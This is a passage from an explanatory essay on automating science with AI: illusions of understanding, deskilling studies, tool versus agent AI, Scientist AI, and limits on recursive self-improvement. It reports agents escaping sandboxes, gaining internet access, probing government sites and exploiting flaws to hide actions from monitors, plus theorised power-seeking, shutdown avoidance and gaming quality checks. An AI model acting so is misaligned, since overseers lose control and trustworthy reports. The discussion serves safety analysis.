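Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, rejects this reply. He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know. Aspirin is a counterexample if he means that every useful result needs an explanation. But he has a good point about choosing what to ask next. If the microbiologist wrongly believes that a pump protects her bacteria, she may ask an agent for a drug that blocks the pump. The bacteria would survive even if the agent gave her an excellent one.

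Ideas can also take a long time to prove useful. Avigad gives the example of the mathematician Bernhard Riemann, who introduced a general way to describe curved spaces in an 1850s lecture. Einstein needed these ideas for his theory of gravity about 60 years later. A training method that rewards an AI system for solving the problem in front of it could not have rewarded the ideas for this later value.

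How much understanding people need before they act should depend on how safely they can test the result. Doctors could give aspirin to a few patients and watch what happened. Sahai asks what we would do if an AI system designed a one-terawatt fusion power plant using principles no one had thought of. A small trial might not reveal how the full-sized plant would fail. Even a mathematical proof that the plant is safe would apply only to a model of it, so somebody would have to judge whether the model matched the real plant.

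Sahai accepts that an AI system might do this better than people, and that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision. He still doesn't want such important decisions to rest on reasons that no human community understands. His objection is partly about safety and partly about who should run the world, and better AI would resolve only the safety concern.

### Thinking that you understand

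People may also not notice that they have stopped understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to explain step by step how they work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain.

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, apply this to AI in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe three illusions, all of which could affect the microbiologist:

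- She reads an agent's clear report on how the bacteria resist gentamicin and thinks she understands it, but couldn't predict what would happen if they lost one of the genes involved.
- She thinks she has considered every explanation, but has considered only those that the agent can test. It works with genetic data, so neither of them thinks about how the bacteria grow together in hospital pipes.
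- She thinks the agent has no point of view, although its suggestions reflect the papers it learned from and the choices of its developers.

Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists who use AI could produce more while understanding less. Their paper is an argument based on earlier research in psychology and the social sciences, not an experiment on such scientists, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

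Good textbooks and confident colleagues can create the same illusions. The microbiologist can test herself using the definition of understanding that Krenn and Champion borrow. Before the agent runs its next experiment, she can write down what she expects to happen and why. If she is usually wrong or can't make a prediction, she doesn't understand the subject as well as she thought. The test takes a few minutes, but scientists who feel sure they understand are the least likely to try it.

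### Science as a shared practice

Some critics think that research by AI leaves out much of what science is. David Leslie, who directs research on ethics at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Undark that "the full-blown shared practice of science" differs from what a computational system does. A model that learns to predict the best answer captures only a small part of that practice. Scientists argue about what results mean and which questions matter, and their values and institutions affect the answers. Past injustices have also determined who gets to do science and whose questions scientists have ignored.

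Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West make a related argument in their online course lesson *The AI Scientist*, named after Sakana AI's system. They argue that papers are a way to share knowledge, and that their value comes from the human understanding they create. Science doesn't exist to make papers the way a television factory exists to make televisions. On this view, an agent that writes a thousand sound papers that nobody reads has contributed almost nothing.

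Bergstrom and West also claim that language models don't reason, which is hard to defend now that one has produced a Navier–Stokes proof verified in Lean. Their argument about papers doesn't depend on this claim, but they overlook results that help people who never read the paper, such as a drug that works.

In a 2025 article, Bergstrom and Joseph Bak-Coleman write that giving work to an AI tool is "a tacit admission that the work is not worth doing by the scientist". But a scientist may delegate worthwhile work because she has something even better to do, which is also why she hires a research assistant. Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman argue more convincingly that scientists under pressure may begin by letting AI format their references and gradually hand over work that used to make them think, such as reviewing other people's papers. Walker similarly sees peer review as a debate in which scientists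 help decide how a new idea enters the literature, not just a search for mistakes.

AI could bring more people into this practice as well as push them out. A scientist at a small university who has no statistician could use an agent to analyse her data and join debates she couldn't have joined before. Agents can also criticise papers. But if agents write the papers, review them and decide what to study next, people may no longer need to persuade each other of anything. Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) argues in *Mathematics and AI* that AI threatens the "human infrastructure" people have built for understanding mathematical truth, but not the truth itself.

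### How would new scientists learn?

Young researchers usually learn judgement by doing research that is slightly too hard for them. The signatories of the open letter say they often choose a student's problem mainly for the skills it will teach. AI can now solve many of these problems. Avigad writes that AI can easily generate results that would have made respectable publications a year ago. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes", which left young researchers little time to adapt.

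Recent studies have tested what people can do without AI after they have worked with it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied school students. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which came from Anthropic, studied programmers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer.

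| Study | People | Design | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey | Classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring chatbot or neither, at random | Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in an exam than those who had used neither |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly junior programmers | Programmers learned a new software library with or without AI, at random | Those who had used AI averaged 50% in a quiz, compared with 67% for the others |
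| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors in Poland | Researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after four centres introduced it | Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after |

The experiments with students and programmers are good evidence that AI can interfere with learning, because participants were randomly assigned to use it or not. They also suggest that using AI for hints and explanations can reduce the harm. Students who used the tutoring chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations generally learned more than those who let it write the code.

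The study of doctors is weaker because it had no control group. The centres also performed many more examinations after they introduced AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or seen different patients. But this study is the only one of the three to suggest that experienced people can lose a skill.

None of these studies followed scientists or measured research judgement, such as knowing when to abandon a hypothesis. They also lasted hours or months, while a scientist takes years to train. It would be useful to randomly assign doctoral students to different rules on using agents and later ask them to find the flaws in a research plan without help.

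Skilled people may get the most out of AI. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who now works at OpenAI, spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old problem without success, then solved it with ChatGPT in 12 hours over three evenings. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that he caught the model's errors and steered it in promising directions. He could do this because he had trained as a mathematician without AI. Ryu worries that a generation of programmers is losing the ability to use debuggers, the tools for finding bugs in code. This is only his impression, but in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the gap between the groups was largest on questions about debugging.

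Universities can still teach skills that machines have, as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. Research training is harder to preserve because laboratories pay doctoral students partly for the results they produce. If an agent can produce those results for a few hundred dollars, the head of a laboratory has less reason to take on a student, even though science will need experienced people in 20 years. Funders might therefore have to pay for training as a benefit in itself.

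### Tools and replacements

People raised some of these objections to earlier tools. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* compares the open letter to Socrates' complaint that writing would weaken people's memories, and to fears about ballpoint pens and electronic calculators. Most such fears proved unfounded, although the article also cites evidence that people use search engines as external memory.

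The comparison works best for the illusions of understanding, which any powerful tool can produce. A biologist looking at an AlphaFold2 structure may think she knows what the protein does when she knows only its shape. A tool can also cause people to lose skills, as may have happened to the Polish doctors. The software that designed the gravitational wave detectors was also a tool, and people set its goal.

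The comparison with calculators works less well for the loss of training and shared debate. A calculator does a step that a mathematician has chosen, and she does the rest of the research herself. After calculators arrived, students still had problems to learn from and mathematicians still had results to argue about. An AI system that does the whole project could take away both.

Replacing scientists with AI also makes a lack of understanding more serious. A scientist who doesn't understand a tool's output often gets stuck, which gives her a practical reason to find out more. An autonomous agent can go straight on to the next experiment, so the research may continue for years before anyone notices that nobody can explain it.

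## Could narrow tools give the benefits without autonomous agents?

Narrow tools could give science many of the benefits of AI, but mostly for problems with a clear measure of success and plenty of data. AlphaFold2 gave biologists over 260 million predicted structures without taking over their projects. If scientists lose understanding and skill mainly by handing over whole projects, one answer is to build more systems like AlphaFold2 and fewer general agents.

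Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University, who worked with Resnik on the duties of scientists who use agents, argued in a 2026 commentary for Newsday that science doesn't need autonomous research tools. He says supporters who claim the tools will save money often leave out the costs of development, environmental damage, human oversight and redoing work after mistakes. In response to the claim that the tools will help with urgent problems such as climate change, he argues that people already know enough to act and mainly need better policies.

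His point about costs is fair, since many published savings are rough estimates by the companies selling the tools. His point about climate change is weaker, because finding better batteries takes research, and those batteries would make good policies cheaper.

Developers often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks what an autonomous system does. Hosseini wants "AI in the loop" instead, with people doing the research and AI checking it. For example, the microbiologist could analyse her 60 bacterial strains herself and have a program warn her that 20 were missing.

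### Three problems for a narrow system

A measurable goal and enough data were two of Kohli's conditions for AlphaFold2's success. The table applies them to three other problems.

| Problem | Measurable goal? | Enough data? | What a narrow system could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | Yes, the gap between the forecast and the weather that follows | Yes, decades of measurements | Nearly the whole task |
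| Finding a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction | Yes, the speed of the reaction | Often not, because each candidate is costly to make and test | Rank candidates for chemists to test |
| Slowing human ageing | Not a quick one, because people live for decades | No, for the same reason | Help with small parts, such as the shape of a protein |

Weather forecasting already has excellent specialist models. Chemists can partly make up for missing data on catalysts by simulating reactions, but a simulation may leave out the impurities that ruin a catalyst in a factory. Ageing researchers can use a substitute for lifespan, such as chemical marks on DNA that change with age. A narrow system might learn which drugs change the marks, but those drugs might not help anyone live longer.

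An agent could do more about ageing than a narrow tool could, because it could connect findings from different fields and plan experiments. But ageing has no quick measure, which also makes the agent's suggestions hard to check. Google DeepMind acknowledges that an agent can propose a genetic change to reverse ageing in cells but can't determine whether the change works. Agents therefore have the biggest advantage over narrow tools on the problems where people find it hardest to check the agents' work.

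Narrow systems also leave scientists with the work between steps, such as merging datasets and writing software. A general agent can do much of this without running the project. If the microbiologist asks it for a script that merges three datasets, it can write the script and stop. Safety may depend on how much an AI system does without permission, not on how many subjects it can handle.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

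In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument about much more powerful AI. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute, a charity that worked on AI safety. The institute expected advanced AI to be an agent that maximises some goal, and wanted to find a safe goal. Karnofsky thought this would probably end in disaster even if 100 leading experts had checked the design. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer option.

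Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking her would serve. Karnofsky said that a tool and an agent can start by calculating which action scores best on the available data. A tool then shows people that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action.

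A tool in this sense can be broad. Co-Scientist consists of several agents, but it comes close to being a broad tool because it can work on many diseases and stops after proposing a list of hypotheses.

Karnofsky also answered some likely objections. If a tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could let it skip reviews of steps that had proved reliable. If AI could improve itself, people could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. Somebody who released a dangerous agent to get ahead of rivals would probably ignore safety theory too, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

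Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he called such a system a "planning Oracle". The comparison with Google Maps is imperfect because a driver can judge a route at a glance, while a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps and side effects. A summary must leave most of them out, and the tool would have to identify which ones the user cares about. A person who approves a plan she can't assess has little more control than if an agent had carried it out without her approval.

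In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. A laboratory might use one service to design proteins and another to plan tests, with no AI system in charge of the project. Drexler criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers.

### Why tools may turn into agents

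The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would find it hard to stick to tools rather than agents. His first reason is competition. A trading firm whose program waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one whose program trades immediately, and laboratories racing to find a drug face similar pressure.

His second reason is that agents can give better answers, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to look something up. A tool has to predict gentamicin resistance from the data it receives, while an agent could request the experiment that would settle its main uncertainty.

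Events since 2016 mostly support Branwen, because the leading companies have all built agents. Co-Scientist also judged novelty much better when it could search the web. But his second reason is weaker for problems with plenty of data, and AlphaFold2 became extremely useful without choosing any of its own data.

Laws can also override competitive pressure. A drug company could get to market sooner by skipping clinical trials, but that is illegal. Branwen's argument is therefore better evidence that tools need legal protection than that they are bound to disappear.

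### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, wants to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this proposal "Scientist AI". Despite the name, the system would explain the world and estimate probabilities rather than run research projects, and people would decide what to do.

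The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose the world model has three theories of why bacteria survive gentamicin:

- They pump the drug out (60% likely).
- The part of the cell that the drug attacks has changed (30%).
- They shelter in a film that the drug can't get through (10%).

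The microbiologist asks whether a drug that blocks the pump would make gentamicin work again. If the chance is 90% under the first theory and 10% under each of the others, the inference machine combines them:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58

It gives 58%, not the 90% implied by the theory it rates most probable. If she then tries the drug and it fails, each theory gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the failure. The pump theory falls to 14%, and the changed-target theory rises to 64%.

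The same method can help choose experiments. A test is most informative when the theories predict different results, so the system can recommend such a test without aiming for any particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue that this removes the need for goal-seeking agents in scientific discovery.

Real problems have too many possible theories to calculate the probabilities exactly, so a neural network would approximate them. Bengio and colleagues want to train the network on a task whose only best solution is the correct probabilities. More computing power should then make the system more accurate. By contrast, they cite evidence that today's systems can become more deceptive with more training.

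They also worry that Scientist AI could influence events through its predictions. A forecast that a candidate will win an election might lead voters who oppose her to stay home. To avoid this, people could ask the AI what would happen in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect.

### Guardrails and wrappers

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was above a limit people had set. There would have to be a limit for the whole project as well as for each action. If an agent took 10,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, about ten would be expected to cause harm.

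Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. But the paper is a research plan, so its claims about safety and usefulness still rest on arguments rather than tests of a finished system.

One objection is that anyone with access could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A programmer could write a loop that queries Scientist AI for the action most likely to make money, carries it out, adds the result to the data and repeats. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor in it still had none. Karnofsky's tools have the same problem, because somebody can replace the instruction to display an action with one to perform it.

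Bengio and colleagues accept that some people may deliberately deploy dangerous AI, which is one reason they want guardrails. Their design could still keep a laboratory that wanted only predictions from getting an agent by mistake. Preventing deliberate misuse would also require controlling who can use the system and what they can connect it to.

### Why autonomy adds risk

If AlphaFold2 gets a structure wrong, the error has no effect until somebody uses the structure. An agent can act on its mistake straight away, and it may also be pursuing the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent can learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training but not afterwards. For example, an agent rewarded for experiments that pass a quality check might learn to aim for passing the check instead of doing good experiments. Its behaviour would look the same either way as long as only good experiments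 passed.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that an agent with a harmless goal may have reason to seek power or avoid being switched off, because both make most goals easier to achieve. Nobody knows how likely this is to cause a catastrophe, and they think that is a reason for caution.

Agents have already ignored smaller limits. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment for running code, but the new model often looked for a way out. In one AI research task, it was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement but went beyond its instructions.

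Good researchers need persistence, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly partly because they gave up too soon. But making agents more persistent could also make them more likely to work around obstacles that people put there deliberately.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 because its agents had acted outside their limits. The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

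In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected this pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites.

OpenAI ended the second pause on 1 October and resumed training, this time without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI first had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

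In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October. OpenAI expects to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

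Restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow a company's research much. In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra models to more secure systems because of the models' possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI measured, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

### Why AI research is a special case

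In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to reach that point safely and can't assume safety research will keep up with AI's other abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly become too capable for people to control.

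An agent that does AI research could introduce a flaw into the code, training data or monitoring of the next model, which might then help build the one after that. Automating yeast biology doesn't create this risk directly. If the Chalmers system makes a mistake about lithium, it may waste a batch of yeast.

People could also run out of time to check each model. If an AI system built its successor in 160 days, and each later model took half as long to build as the one before, the sixth successor would take only five days. Progress might slow down instead, because experiments need computing power and good ideas may get harder to find.

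AI can speed up research long before it works alone. In August, Der Spiegel (2026) reported the sceptical view that people still decide which parts of the code AI should improve and have to check its work line by line. But in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

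### Proposals to slow it down

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, although it says no incident caused the delay.

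Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would lead to dangerous AI, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because Anthropic's promise applies only to the newest model, so older ones could keep working on its successor. Waits of 60 days would add almost a year at most.

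Pachocki has proposed that laboratories share a limit on model capability until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One possible measure of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But laboratories use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing this score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

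### Could automated research make AI safer?

If AI can help with alignment and defence, as OpenAI hopes, stopping all automated AI research would have a safety cost of its own.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He wants an early pause in AI research and development, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

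OpenAI's argument is strongest for safety work that people can easily check. When its agents found a way out of a sandbox, staff could repeat the escape, fix the flaw and try again. An agent's claim that a new model is honest is much harder to check, because a dishonest model might pass the same tests. Agents could therefore do a lot of useful security work while people still decide whether to trust a model.

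### Misuse in biology

A different risk in biology is that somebody could use AI to make a weapon. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists bioterrorism separately from losing control of AI. The two need different precautions, because an agent that obeys every instruction is under control but could still help a terrorist.

Narrow tools can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their drug-design software had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours after they changed it to look for toxicity instead of avoiding it. They didn't make any of the molecules, and a design alone isn't a weapon. An agent could add to the danger by helping someone with little training through the steps that a narrow tool leaves out.

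Companies can make their AI refuse dangerous requests, and governments can restrict access to sensitive data on viruses. Hosseini doubts that refusals are enough, citing a Financial Times investigation that found people could remove some models' safeguards in under ten minutes with openly available software. Laboratories that make DNA or chemicals to order should therefore check what they are making and for whom, regardless of whether a person, a narrow tool or an agent designed it.

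### Combining agents, tools and human approval

Scientists can combine agents and narrow tools by giving an agent access to narrow models. The microbiologist's agent could search the literature for proteins that might cause resistance, use AlphaFold2 to predict their shapes and discard ideas that depend on regions predicted with low confidence. It could then propose an experiment and wait for her approval. She would still choose the objective and judge the evidence, while the agent did most of the work in between.

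She can't usefully approve everything. If an agent made 400 requests a day and she spent a minute on each, she would need almost seven hours, and would probably start clicking "yes" without reading. It would be better to let the agent search papers and analyse copies of data freely, but require approval before it does any of the following:

- changes the research question or the measure of success
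- orders materials or starts a physical experiment
- sends anything outside the laboratory
- gains access to new data, tools or computing power

She could relax some of these rules as the agent built up a good record, as Karnofsky suggested for data collection. But a good record with yeast wouldn't justify letting it work on a dangerous virus.

Requiring approval also works only if the agent can't get around it. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them, so a written instruction to ask first isn't enough. The agent shouldn't have the passwords or network access it would need to act without permission, and somebody other than the agent should keep the logs.

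These precautions take time, and Branwen's point about competition still applies. A laboratory that waits a day for each approval may publish later than one that doesn't. Funders could reduce this pressure by requiring the same approvals from every laboratory they support and paying for the staff who review the requests.
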